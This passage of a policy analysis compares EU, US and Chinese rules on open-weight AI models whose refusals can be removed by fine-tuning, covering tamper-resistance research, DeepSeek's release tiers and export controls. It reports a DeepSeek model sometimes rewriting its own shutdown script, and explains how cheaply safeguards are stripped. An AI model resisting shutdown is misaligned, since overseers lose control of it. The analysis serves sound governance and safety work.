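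The framework also has a category of "derivative risks", meaning indirect effects on society and the environment, such as lost jobs and the electricity that data centres use, rather than risks from derivative models. The proposed remedies include adversarial training, open-source and supply-chain security, and kill switches. A developer can use a kill switch on its own servers but has no way to operate one on someone else's computer.

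TC260 released version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026. The state news agency's announcement, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), says the new version updates the risk categories and the measures against them. In a state media report, 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), an official from the CAC's data and technology centre said that China still lacks regular professional testing of safety guardrails, contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components. If China does not yet regularly test working guardrails, it is probably not close to requiring tests of models with their refusals removed.

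### What the EU asks about removable safeguards

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and to assess and mitigate the risks. Adversarial testing means trying to make a model misbehave. The article does not mention changes to the weights, so a provider could argue that testing with prompts alone is enough.

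The Code of Practice makes that argument harder to defend. Signatories to its Safety and Security chapter commit to making their safety measures robust enough to withstand adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks. They must also take into account how they release the model. Refusals that are good enough for a hosted chatbot, where the company can watch for abuse, may therefore not be good enough for a model that anyone can download.

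Under the chapter, evaluators should also draw out a model's abilities about as well as realistic attackers could. For an open-weight model, these attackers include anyone who can download free software for removing refusals. Together, these provisions mean that a signatory publishing a systemic-risk model should run a tampering test, although the Code doesn't use that term.

A strict reading of the robustness requirement would prevent a developer that relied on refusals from ever publishing an open-weight model, because no developer has shown that its refusals can withstand someone determined to remove them. A more workable reading lets the developer disregard its refusals. It would then have to show that the risk is acceptable without them, either because the model lacks the dangerous ability or because existing models already offer the same ability. The Code also lists staged access as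 a possible measure, which can include withholding the weights at first.

These duties apply to few open-weight models, because models below the systemic-risk threshold, such as DeepSeek-V3, are exempt unless the Commission designates them as posing systemic risk. The AI Office can test models itself, but it could not undo a release.

### What CAISI tests

In July 2026, CAISI and the UK's AISI jointly tested what Kimi K3 could do and found it significantly weaker at cyberattacks than the newest closed models. Removing the model's refusals would make the results of a refusal test obsolete, but not this finding. Refusals can only have lowered Kimi K3's score, so the finding is better read as a minimum for what a modified copy can do.

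CAISI's evaluation of GLM-5.2 covered both capabilities and safeguards. A tampering test would have revealed little more about cyberattacks, because the released model already helped with working attack code. It would have revealed more about biology, where the model blocked some questions.

People who modify a model can also improve its abilities, so a test of the released weights is a less reliable guide to the worst case. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, a peer-reviewed survey (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), cites evidence that fine-tuning on a few examples and letting a model reason for longer can raise its performance well above what the developer advertised. It also reports that researchers understand these latent abilities poorly in open-weight models.

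CAISI's tests create no duties for developers. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose AI Risk Management Framework is also voluntary, as Özcan and colleagues note. California's SB 53 requires large developers to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk but largely lets them choose the tests. A developer could publish an accurate summary of a test of its hosted service, and readers would learn almost nothing from it about the weights the developer has put online.

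### DeepSeek's policy of 3 December 2026

The most detailed published rules in China for testing before an open-weight release come from a company, DeepSeek, which published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risk on 3 December 2026. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, which are nearly the same four risks that signatories of the EU's Code must always assess.

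DeepSeek now approves hosted services and open-weight releases separately. A model cleared for its website does not automatically qualify for download, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI, It's Just Making Its Smartest Future Models* (2026). For each risk, evaluators assess what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available for that type of release reduce the risk enough. Yicai gives deception as an example, since a model that can deceive people may not tend to do so.

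DeepSeek then compares the model with two sets of existing models and puts it in one of three tiers. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains that DeepSeek sets the tier separately for each risk. A model with mediocre overall scores can therefore still face the strictest conditions because of its hacking ability.

| Tier | Model's level in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
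|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, below the frontier models | Red-line analysis, strict mitigation, a test without guardrails, consideration of a staged release, and committee approval |
| L3 | At or above the frontier models | No release unless a red-line analysis shows a documented safety margin, plus committee approval |

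DeepSeek's red-line analysis compares the risk that remains after mitigation with the level the company considers unacceptable. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), the fullest press account of the policy, reports that for L2 models DeepSeek also prefers safeguards that still work after release. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the company can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to the news site ifeng.

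A new DeepSeek ethics committee of at least seven people must approve open-weight releases at L2 and L3. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* reports that its members come from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and that it may invite outside experts. ChinaTechNews adds that safety evaluation teams must be independent of those that manage releases. That separation is useful, but the committee includes people from the product and operations teams, who have an interest in launching models.

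Each new model will come with a public model card that confirms the assessment and summarises the results and the reasons for release. DeepSeek has not committed to publishing its full analysis of safety margins, and it relies on expert judgement where it could have set numerical limits. Outsiders will therefore find it hard to tell whether an L3 model had a wide or very narrow safety margin.

The licence is another weak point. 程 reports that licence and acceptable-use terms will cover the harms the policy identifies, while ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek will keep using the MIT licence. The standard MIT licence lets people use and modify the material for any purpose, so DeepSeek would have to put restrictions in a separate document, and they probably would not bind someone who received the weights under the MIT licence alone.

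### How much the tiers would hold back

DeepSeek often publishes some of the strongest open-weight models, so each new flagship will usually match or exceed existing open-weight models in at least one risk area. L2 is therefore likely to be the usual tier for its flagships. If open models stay several months behind closed ones, few will reach L3.

A relative scale also shifts whenever DeepSeek or a competitor publishes a stronger model, because that model becomes the new reference and the next one can have the same ability and count as L1. The argument for this approach is that a second model adds little danger if people can already download an equally capable one, but a series of small increases can add up to a large one. DeepSeek seems aware of the problem, since 程 reports that its evaluators must record both the marginal and the cumulative contribution to each risk. The press accounts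 do not describe a cumulative total at which releases must stop.

### Whether the policy covers removal of built-in safeguards

"Testing without guardrails" appears to mean testing the model's raw weights, not a model whose trained-in safeguards have been removed. Yicai and TechNode both describe it as testing without service-level safeguards. In 程's account, "guardrails" are the external protections around the service, and the policy treats behaviour trained into the model separately, as the model's own safety. None of the accounts mentions fine-tuning the model on harmful examples or editing out its refusals before the test.

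The accounts also differ about which models DeepSeek will test this way. 程 lists the test among the conditions for L2, while Yicai and TechNode report that it applies to every candidate for open release. Testing every candidate would make more sense, because even an L1 model loses its filters when somebody downloads it.

The policy still offers some protection against tampering because the tiers depend largely on ability. A model that is excellent at hacking belongs in L2 or L3 even if it refuses to hack. This protection works only if DeepSeek's evaluators get past the refusals when they measure ability. If they count a refusal as a failed task, a dangerous model could end up in L1. The simplest remedy would be for the policy to require ability tests on a version trained not to refuse, which DeepSeek could make more easily than any outsider.

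A model's test results can depend heavily on whether its safeguards are on. DeepSeek commissioned the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI to evaluate DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 independently, and Concordia published its assessment on 25 November. In one test, the model sometimes tried to rewrite the script that would shut it down. According to ChinaTechNews, it did so 40% of the time without provider-side guardrails and 12% of the time with them.

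The service result alone would have led readers to underestimate the rate for a downloaded copy by more than two-thirds. The size of that gap is uncertain without the number of runs. With 25 runs of each, for example, the rates would mean ten attempts against three, and chance could explain part of the difference. Both figures also come from a model with its training intact. Removing its refusals could raise the rate of attempts to avoid shutdown, lower it or leave it unchanged, and finding out would require a tampering test.

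### Safeguards that resist tampering

If developers could make refusals permanent, testing the raw weights would be enough. Some researchers have tried to do this by simulating attacks on a model during training, so that it learns to withstand them. Others have used "unlearning" to try to erase dangerous knowledge a model has already learned.

Defences against the removal of safeguards have performed poorly so far. Casper and colleagues report that a few dozen steps of adversarial fine-tuning have consistently undone safeguards built with the leading fine-tuning and unlearning methods. In each step, the attacker adjusts the weights once, usually with a small batch of examples. Developers of defences often report that their models withstand thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but when other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best last only several hundred steps. The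 defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

Those figures are hard to compare because they use different units. With 32 examples in each step, an attack of 300 steps uses 9,600 examples, so part of the apparent gap could come from how researchers count. Either way, Casper and colleagues point out that even an attack of thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding suitable training data may be a greater obstacle for an attacker than paying for the computing, though nobody knows how great.

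The most promising approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data. In 2025 experiments that the survey covers, O'Brien and colleagues filtered out material related to biological threats. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, and the resulting model resisted thousands of steps of fine-tuning. However, the filter also removed many harmless documents.

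Filtering has limits that matter for law:

- It seems to work for whole fields of science or engineering but not for tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to refuse. China's data rules mostly target content of the second kind.
- A model that knows nothing about a biological threat can still answer questions if the user gives it a textbook or a scientific paper to read.
- Offensive hacking and defensive security use much of the same knowledge, so a filter may not be able to remove one and keep the other.
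- Results vary with the details. Another group found that one form of filtering had no useful effect on gpt-oss.

Moonshot's decision to reduce the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro before release raises the same question. If the company left the relevant data out of training, the reduction could be fairly durable. If it trained the ability away afterwards, a modifier may be able to restore it with little effort.

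Besides fine-tuning, people can weaken safeguards by deleting parts of a model's network, merging the model with another or compressing it. Casper and colleagues found that researchers had not yet properly tested tamper-resistant methods against these changes.

### Whether a law could require tampering tests

If the law let developers publish only models whose safeguards no one can remove, they could not, for now, publish capable models. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough data and fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can at best make removal harder. A weaker rule might require safeguards to survive, say, 1,000 steps of fine-tuning. Developers could then design for that particular attack and leave the model open to others. Safeguards that met the rule could also fail at 1,001 steps, which would take an attacker almost no extra effort.

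Requiring the test is more realistic than requiring resistance. The table compares what existing assessments cover.

| Assessment | Host's filters | Built-in refusals | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese filing | Off for the main test of answers | Working | Required in practice for public services |
| EU Code of Practice | Depends on the form of release | Developer should consider fine-tuning attacks | Voluntary way to meet binding duties |
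| CAISI on GLM-5.2 | None in a downloaded copy | Working | None |
| DeepSeek's policy | Off for open releases | Apparently working | None |
| OpenAI on gpt-oss | Off | Trained away | None |

OpenAI ran a tampering test on gpt-oss before release, which shows that a developer can do so. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before publication. Leaving testing to developers has therefore produced very few such tests. It also makes the level of risk depend on the least careful company, because Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can release, with minimal evaluation, a model that another considers too dangerous to publish.

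The main objection to a legal duty to run tampering tests is that there is no agreed way to run them. Results depend on the training data, the settings and the kind of attack, and researchers measure an attack's size in tokens, steps, computing power or effort. A developer wanting a good result could attack its own model half-heartedly. Two research groups have recently published toolkits for tampering tests, but neither covers the full range of attacks.

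That objection applies more to a fixed pass mark than to the test itself. A law could require developers to spend at least a stated amount on the attack, use more than one method and let an outside evaluator repeat it. The developer would then report what the modified model could do, which is the information a regulator needs, rather than how many steps the refusals lasted. Limiting the duty to large developers would spare university groups, and large developers would spend little on the attacks because current safeguards are so cheap to remove. Properly measuring what the modified model can do would cost more, particularly in biology, where evaluators need experts to judge the answers.

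China could add such a test to its standard, but its filing process covers only companies that offer a public service. The EU could add it to the Code or to later technical standards without amending the Act. In the United States, Congress or a state would have to require it by law, or developers would have to run it voluntarily. In all three, the test would do little good after the weights were published, and it would prevent harm only if the developer or a regulator were able and willing to withhold them.

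## Whether governments control the publication of weights

A government that wants to keep a dangerous model out of circulation has to act before the developer uploads it, while one known company holds the files. Withholding the weights is also the only reversible choice, since the company can still publish them later. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter opposing restrictions with more than 200 signatories, including Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, acknowledges that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse.

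Blocking a model's release achieves less if developers elsewhere will soon publish one as good. If a foreign open-weight model will match it in four months, the block delays access to those capabilities by four months at most. Governments also have reasons other than safety to withhold technology, such as protecting their own companies' lead. Export law can serve both safety and these other aims, and in China and the United States it is the closest thing to a legal power over publication.

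### China's Announcement No. 48

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries issued Announcement No. 48, which proposes adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. The announcement also temporarily requires exporters to register before exporting anything on the proposed list. The commerce ministry took comments on the proposal until 15 November (商务部, 2026).

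| | Proposed catalogue | Registration |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Draft | In force since 16 October 2026 |
| Exporter's duty | Get a licence for "restricted" technology and do not export "prohibited" technology | Enter the details in the ministry's online system first |
| Official decision | Grant or refuse a licence | None described in the announcement |
| Duration | Indefinite once adopted | Until the revised catalogue takes effect |

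The ministries had published no amended draft or final catalogue by 28 October, according to Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), an explainer based on the ministry's own pages. The consultation still had more than two weeks to run. *AI 企业出海（三）* (刘, 蒋 and colleagues, 2026) explains that China has a separate Export Control Law for dual-use items (goods and technology with both civilian and military uses). Announcement No. 48 concerns only the technology catalogue.

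Under the draft's annex, a large model is restricted if it meets any one of three conditions:

- its training took at least 10^26 operations
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
- it ranks in the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

The annex would also restrict models of any size trained on what Chinese law calls "important data" and prohibit the export of those trained on "core data", a more sensitive category.

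The compute threshold is the same as California's, but Chinese developers' models will rarely reach it. Many of them use only a small share of their parameters for each token, which keeps training compute low. DeepSeek-V3, for example, was trained with far less compute than the threshold.

The other two conditions are easier to meet. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily reported in July. 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, also puts Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 above 2 trillion. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion, but 荣 places it in the global top ten, which would be enough. The ranking condition will catch efficient models that a fixed parameter threshold would miss. But a developer can't be sure where its model will rank until release day, because the ranking depends on what competitors publish in the meantime.

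### What happens to open releases

The announcement excludes technology that has already entered the public domain through open-sourcing or academic papers. On 荣's reading, the exclusion covers the published versions of Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro but not ERNIE 5.0, which is closed.

A new open release does not qualify, because its weights are not yet public when the developer decides to upload them. But in the commerce ministry's published answers to reporters, a spokesperson listed the open-sourcing of AI technology among the cases that would get "automatic licensing" and similar help, so that companies could export practically as soon as they reported it. The controls would not cover access through programming interfaces, websites and apps, even if the underlying model was restricted. Companies would need a licence to install a restricted model on servers abroad, but could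 get an automatic one if they used their own overseas cloud.

An automatic licence can help only with restricted technology. A lawyer who took part in the drafting discussions said that companies could not export prohibited technology at all once the rules took effect, according to *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026) by 玉渊谭天, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. A developer that had trained a model on core data therefore could not rely on the promised automatic licence to publish the model's weights.

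The announcement did not end China's large open releases, though some early coverage raised that possibility, including Saillofest (2026) in *Pékin prépare un contrôle inédit sur l’exportation de ses modèles d’IA*, published the same day. That evening, 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reported the exclusion for past releases and the automatic licence for future ones. 玉渊谭天 reported that by 22 October DeepSeek and MiniMax, a Shanghai AI company, had registered and gone ahead with open releases and overseas licensing. On 23 October, MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange that it had registered some of its models for both purposes.

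On the registration form, exporters identify themselves and the recipient, and state where the technology is going, what it is for and how much the deal is worth. The announcement sets no standard that a model must meet, so ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) overstated these registrations by describing them as an approval. The form is poorly suited to an open release, since the recipient is anyone with an internet connection and the price is usually zero. Exporters decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list. Registration applies when they transfer ownership abroad, license technology for use abroad or come under foreign control, or when the ministry tells them to register. An open release fits best under licensing, because an open licence permits use everywhere.

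Registration still gives the ministry advance notice of large releases, which allows the government to intervene informally. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, August 2026) argues that Beijing could certainly stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, "whether through legal or other means". It concludes that officials did not consider the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. This assumes that officials examined the risk before each release, which they may not have done. That explanation will be less plausible for releases that companies have registered.

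The promised licence also gives developers less protection than the exclusion does, because officials could stop granting it automatically, whereas an excluded release needs no permission. Officials and legal experts have discussed much stricter rules for open releases than those in the October draft. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report from July, described meetings at which the commerce ministry discussed limits on the most advanced models, open and closed, with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. At a roundtable in May, Chinese legal experts had proposed a simple filing for basic open-source tools, security reviews for more advanced ones, and a ban on public release, or a restriction to domestic use, for the most sensitive frontier models.

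### Whether China's draft is about safeguards

The ministry cited safety among its reasons. Its spokesperson said that malicious groups could use some of the listed technologies to attack critical infrastructure if they obtained them, and that the controls would help keep AI under human control. Chinese state media placed more emphasis on preventing technology from leaking abroad. In Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), analysts said the update was needed to keep core technologies from leaving the country. 玉渊谭天 mentioned illegal transfers and sensitive technology exported under the guise of business cooperation. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) linked the draft to competition with Washington.

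荣 traces the policy partly to Manus, an AI agent company that moved its headquarters and core staff from China to Singapore in 2025. Meta agreed that December to buy it for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. In April 2026, Chinese authorities ordered the parties to cancel the deal, in a dispute that did not involve removable safeguards.

The draft's rules fit the leakage explanation better than the safety one. None of the three conditions for large models depends on whether a model refuses harmful requests, such as writing ransomware, or on how easily someone could remove those refusals. The draft also makes open release one of the easiest ways to export a restricted model. Officials who were mainly worried about modified copies would put the strictest controls on open releases, because they let anyone change the weights.

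The draft makes sense as an attempt to keep know-how in China while the finished models spread. A foreign buyer of a Chinese AI company would get the training data, methods and engineering behind its models, which the weights don't reveal. Concern about leakage doesn't fully explain the draft, because open releases also give the weights to China's competitors. Webster points out that these releases help Chinese developers attract users, investors and cloud customers.

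Two entries in the draft come closer to addressing misuse. One would prohibit exporting AI technology that generates and mutates malicious code, and the other would restrict exporting AI-assisted technology for finding software vulnerabilities. If someone in Shenzhen fine-tuned an open model specifically to write malware and posted it on a foreign site, that could well count as exporting a prohibited technology, and no automatic licence would be available. It is less clear whether the prohibition would cover a general-purpose model with its refusals removed. Such a model may write the same malware on request, but its maker did not design it for that, and an entry broad enough to include it might also include GLM-5.2 as Z.ai released it.

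### American export law and published files

The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations, the main US export controls, generally do not apply to "published" software and technology, meaning anything available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. Weights that anyone may download and share fit this description. An American developer can therefore release them worldwide without an export licence, including to countries to which it could not sell advanced chips.

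The exclusion has exceptions. Publishers of some encryption software must notify the government, and certain computer files for making firearms remain controlled even when someone posts them online. The firearms exception is a useful precedent for those who want to control weights, because it also covers files that give anyone who downloads them a dangerous ability. Commerce could in principle write a similar exception for weights, though it would face the constitutional objections discussed below.

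The department has written one control specifically for weights, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which it issued in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The framework would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models to most countries. The threshold was again 10^26 training operations. It exempted open weights because the department judged that the benefits of publishing them outweighed the risks at the time. A company could therefore have published its weights without a licence, though it would have needed one to send unpublished weights to a single customer in India. The Trump administration rescinded the framework in May 2025, before its main requirements took effect.

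On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any export of its hosted models Mythos and Fable. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), which called the step unprecedented, says the requirement extended to access by foreign nationals anywhere, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all customers (Khawam, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, 2026).

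The US government was concerned that foreign military intelligence services might misuse the models. The Straits Times reported that by early July the government had lifted the controls on Fable after new safeguards were in place, while Mythos remained available only to some trusted American organisations. This is the American measure most clearly connected to safeguards, but it depended on Anthropic's control over access. An open-weight developer could not make the same agreement, because users could remove any safeguard it added to satisfy the department as soon as the weights were public.

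It is uncertain whether Commerce could use such a letter to stop an open release, even if it sent the letter before the upload. The regulations can apply to weights that are still unpublished, but they do not generally require permission to publish, and they exclude weights that are available to everyone. A letter sent to the developer after publication would achieve nothing. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only if applied at the right chokepoints.

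### The American dispute over open models

American officials have treated open models mostly as a question of competition with China. In July, a senior White House official did not rule out executive action on China-related concerns about open-source models, according to Semafor's *White House not ruling out action on open-source AI models* (2026). It also described a wish to strengthen American open-model developers, who fear losing ground to Chinese ones. A Commerce Department draft on Chinese open models never became a rule. The June executive order created only a voluntary review before release.

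An American restriction on Chinese models could keep them out of American products, but unlike a restriction on American releases, it could not stop developers from publishing the models or criminals from downloading them. It would therefore do little to address removable safeguards, since the people most likely to misuse a modified copy are the least likely to obey a ban.

The open letter of 24 July argues against restrictions of both kinds. Its signatories say that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that outside researchers find flaws that a closed developer might miss. They also warn that early restrictions would drive innovation overseas. They ask for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms".

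The trouble Hugging Face had with American models when it was broken into gives the defenders' argument some support. The comparison with open-source software is weaker. Users install a repair for a flawed program because the flaw endangers them, but people who want a model's refusals gone will keep the version without them. Waiting for demonstrated harm is also a poor rule for publishing weights, because no one can reverse the decision, although it would be reasonable for a hosted service that the company can correct.

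Many of the letter's signatories have a commercial interest in open weights. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, Hugging Face hosts them, and Venice sells access to an uncensored model. This interest helps explain why the letter includes no test for when a model would be too dangerous to publish, though it does not refute the signatories' arguments.

Anthropic did not sign the letter, but this is weak evidence of its views, since a company can reject a letter without favouring a ban. 玉渊谭天 attributes to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, a plan for a coalition of democracies to control the AI supply chain and isolate rivals. That plan is about which countries get advanced AI, so a company could support it without supporting a licence requirement for every open release.

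### The First Amendment argument

If Congress or the Commerce Department required a licence to publish weights, developers would probably challenge the requirement under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. American courts are especially suspicious of laws that require official permission to publish.

The argument depends first on whether weights are speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export controls on encryption, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Weights are a less convincing example because, unlike source code, they are billions of numbers that nobody learns much from reading, and most people download them only to run them. But researchers do study weights to learn how a model works, and they publish weights to share their results.

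In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers the question unsettled but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections regardless. The classic list of such protections comes from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which the Supreme Court struck down a film-licensing system. The Court held that a censor must decide quickly, that a court must be able to review the decision promptly, and that the censor must bear the burden of justifying a refusal.

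Applied to weights, these conditions would allow a short delay for testing but not an open-ended one. A classified threshold, like the one in the voluntary federal review, would also be hard to defend under them, because a developer cannot effectively contest a standard it isn't allowed to read.

A licence that depended on whether a model could carry out a cyberattack would resemble other controls on dangerous tools, while a rule against publishing models without refusals would depend on which requests a model answers. That looks more like a restriction on content, so courts would probably review it more strictly. The Constitution may therefore make it easier for Congress to regulate dangerous abilities than missing safeguards. Regulating abilities is also the better policy if anyone can remove the safeguards after release.

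### The EU's dual-use rules

The EU's AI Act requires no permission to publish a model, though developers of models with systemic risk must assess that risk first. The Dual-Use Regulation of 2021 requires licences to export listed sensitive items from the EU, including software and technology sent electronically. The list has no entry specifically for AI weights, and it excludes software and technology "in the public domain", meaning available without restrictions on further dissemination. Items can qualify for this exclusion even if ordinary copyright terms apply. An ordinary open release therefore needs no licence under the regulation, for much the same reason as under American law.

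One existing EU control could apply to some modified copies. It covers software specially designed or modified to generate or deliver "intrusion software", which is roughly software that evades a computer's defences to extract data or take control. A modifier in Paris who trained a model specifically for that purpose and sold it privately to a customer outside the EU might need a licence. If the modifier posted the same weights for anyone to download, the public-domain exclusion would probably apply. The regulation also has catch-all rules for unlisted items meant for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons or for certain military uses. Those rules generally depend on what the exporter knows, or has been told by the authorities, about the end use, and someone who uploads weights to a public site usually knows nothing about who downloads them.

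The exclusions in all three regimes make it easy to publish a modified copy of a model that is already open. Suppose someone removes Kimi K3's refusals and uploads the result. An upload from San Francisco or Paris would normally fall outside export controls because anyone can freely download the file. A modifier in Shanghai could argue that the technology was already public. The ministry could reply that the altered weights are new and still have 2.8 trillion parameters, but even then the draft would provide for an automatic licence, and the missing refusals would not count against the application.

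## Whether removing safeguards is itself unlawful

Removing the refusals from an open-weight model is not in itself an offence under the main AI and criminal laws of the EU, the United States and China. Someone who does this can still break the law through what they design the modified model to do, how they distribute it or what they generate with it. The closest thing to a ban on removal is an EU rule that has applied since 2 December 2026 to systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

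Arguments about "uncensored" models often run together four acts that the law treats differently.

| Act | EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the weights in private | No ban | No ban | No ban |
| Publishing the modified copy | Ban on some image, video and audio systems; criminal law on hacking tools | Generally lawful; some state laws on tools for sexual deepfakes | No general ban; criminal law on hacking tools and on knowingly helping crime |
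| Offering a service built on it | Same ban, plus duties to mark AI output | No general ban; state rules for some services | Provider must prevent illegal content |
| Using it to cause harm | Ordinary criminal law | Ordinary criminal law | Ordinary criminal law |

### Changing the weights in private

Someone who trains a model on their own computer to stop refusing requests, and does nothing else with it, is outside all three sets of AI rules. The EU's AI Act mostly applies once someone puts a model or system on the market or uses it professionally. China's rules cover services offered to the public, and the American rules cover very large developers.

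Hacking laws don't cover this either, because they punish access to a computer without permission, and a modifier works on their own machine with files that the developer gave away. An American developer might invoke section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. But the modifier already has the weights, and a trained refusal only affects what the model writes. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to create an exemption from section 1201 for researchers who test AI systems, finding that the obstacles they described came mainly from companies' control of their own platforms.

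A person can still commit a crime by generating content in private. In *United States v. Anderegg*, federal prosecutors accused a Wisconsin man of using Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model, to make obscene images of children. In 2025 the trial judge dismissed the charge of possessing the images at home, on constitutional grounds, but kept the charge of producing them. The government appealed the dismissal. The charges concerned the images, so whether he had altered the model did not matter.

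### What licence terms add

A developer can use its licence to prohibit what the law allows. The MIT licence has no such prohibitions and lets anyone use, modify, publish and sell the material as long as they keep the copyright and permission notice. Other licences come with a use policy. Meta's policy for its Llama 3.2 models prohibits intentionally removing safety measures, as well as uses such as creating malware.

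| Act | MIT licence | Licence with a policy like Llama 3.2's |
|---|---|---|
| Removing refusals in private | Allowed | Breach |
| Publishing the modified copy | Allowed if the notice stays with it | Breach |
| Selling access to it | Allowed | Breach |
| Using it for crime | No term against it, but the law still applies | Breach as well as a crime |

Normally only the developer or another rights holder can enforce these terms. A regulator can't fine someone for breaching Meta's policy, and a victim usually can't sue under a contract between two other parties.

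The developer could claim breach of contract, but a contract binds only people who have agreed to it, and someone who got the weights from another site may never have seen the terms. A copyright claim would not require agreement. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a US appeals court held that someone who breaks the conditions of an open-source software licence can infringe copyright. People wrote the code in that case, but courts have not settled whether copyright also protects a model's weights, which training software sets automatically.

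A developer that won its case would still struggle to show that it had lost money on a model it gave away. Its most practical remedies are to end the modifier's licence and ask hosting sites to remove the modified copy. A use policy therefore works best against an established company that sells access to a modified model, and worst against an anonymous account. Unless the developer writes in an exception for good motives, a researcher who removes a model's refusals to study them could also be in breach.

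### Tools made for hacking

Publishing a modified copy can be a crime if its maker designed it for crime. A 2013 EU directive requires member states to criminalise distributing software "designed or adapted primarily" for certain hacking offences, if the distributor intends people to use it for them. Article 285 of China's Criminal Law makes it a crime to supply programs made specially for breaking into computers, or to supply other programs to someone the supplier knows will use them for that purpose. American prosecutors rely more on general rules about conspiracy and helping others commit crimes, which usually require a link to a particular crime.

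The modified GLM-5.3 that Hugging Face removed in October shows why purpose matters. Its maker had advertised it for offensive hacking, which is evidence of its purpose. Prosecutors would have had a weaker case if the maker had recommended the same weights for security research, although the model would have been just as useful to a criminal.

### The EU's new prohibition

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the AI omnibus, added two prohibited practices to Article 5 of the AI Act. One covers systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video, audio or similar material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. The other covers child sexual abuse material, unless national law provides a defence for acting with a legitimate purpose. *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (Radel-Cormann, 2026) gives medical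 and scientific purposes as examples.

The European Commission had not proposed either ban. The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, and the European Parliament each added a version in March 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The Council was concerned about "nudifier" apps, which undress people in photographs. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

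A provider breaks the ban if producing such material is the system's intended purpose. A provider with a different purpose breaks it only if two conditions are both met:

- The system's design, training, capabilities or features make the material "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without requiring significant technical modification".
- The system lacks "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures and other safeguards to reliably prevent" the material, "taking into account reasonably foreseeable misuse", and "to correct observed or reported misuse".

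Recital 12 of the European Union's regulation gives examples of suitable measures, including data cleaning, refusal training, filters, usage restrictions and abuse detection. Of the technical measures, only data cleaning and refusal training still have an effect once the weights are downloaded, and someone who modifies the model can undo the refusal training.

Deployers break the ban only by using a system for the purpose of producing the prohibited material, including after getting round its safeguards. According to the recital, the ban doesn't cover lawful uses of a system that lacks adequate safeguards. This is the clearest sign in EU law that working with an unsafeguarded model is not in itself prohibited.

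The ban also doesn't cover language models that only produce text. The Act doesn't treat people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes as deployers. They are subject to national criminal law instead. A 2024 EU directive on violence against women gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise publishing some sexual deepfakes.

The day after the ban began to apply, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU, but one day is too soon to judge the ban.

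### Whether the ban reaches the original developer

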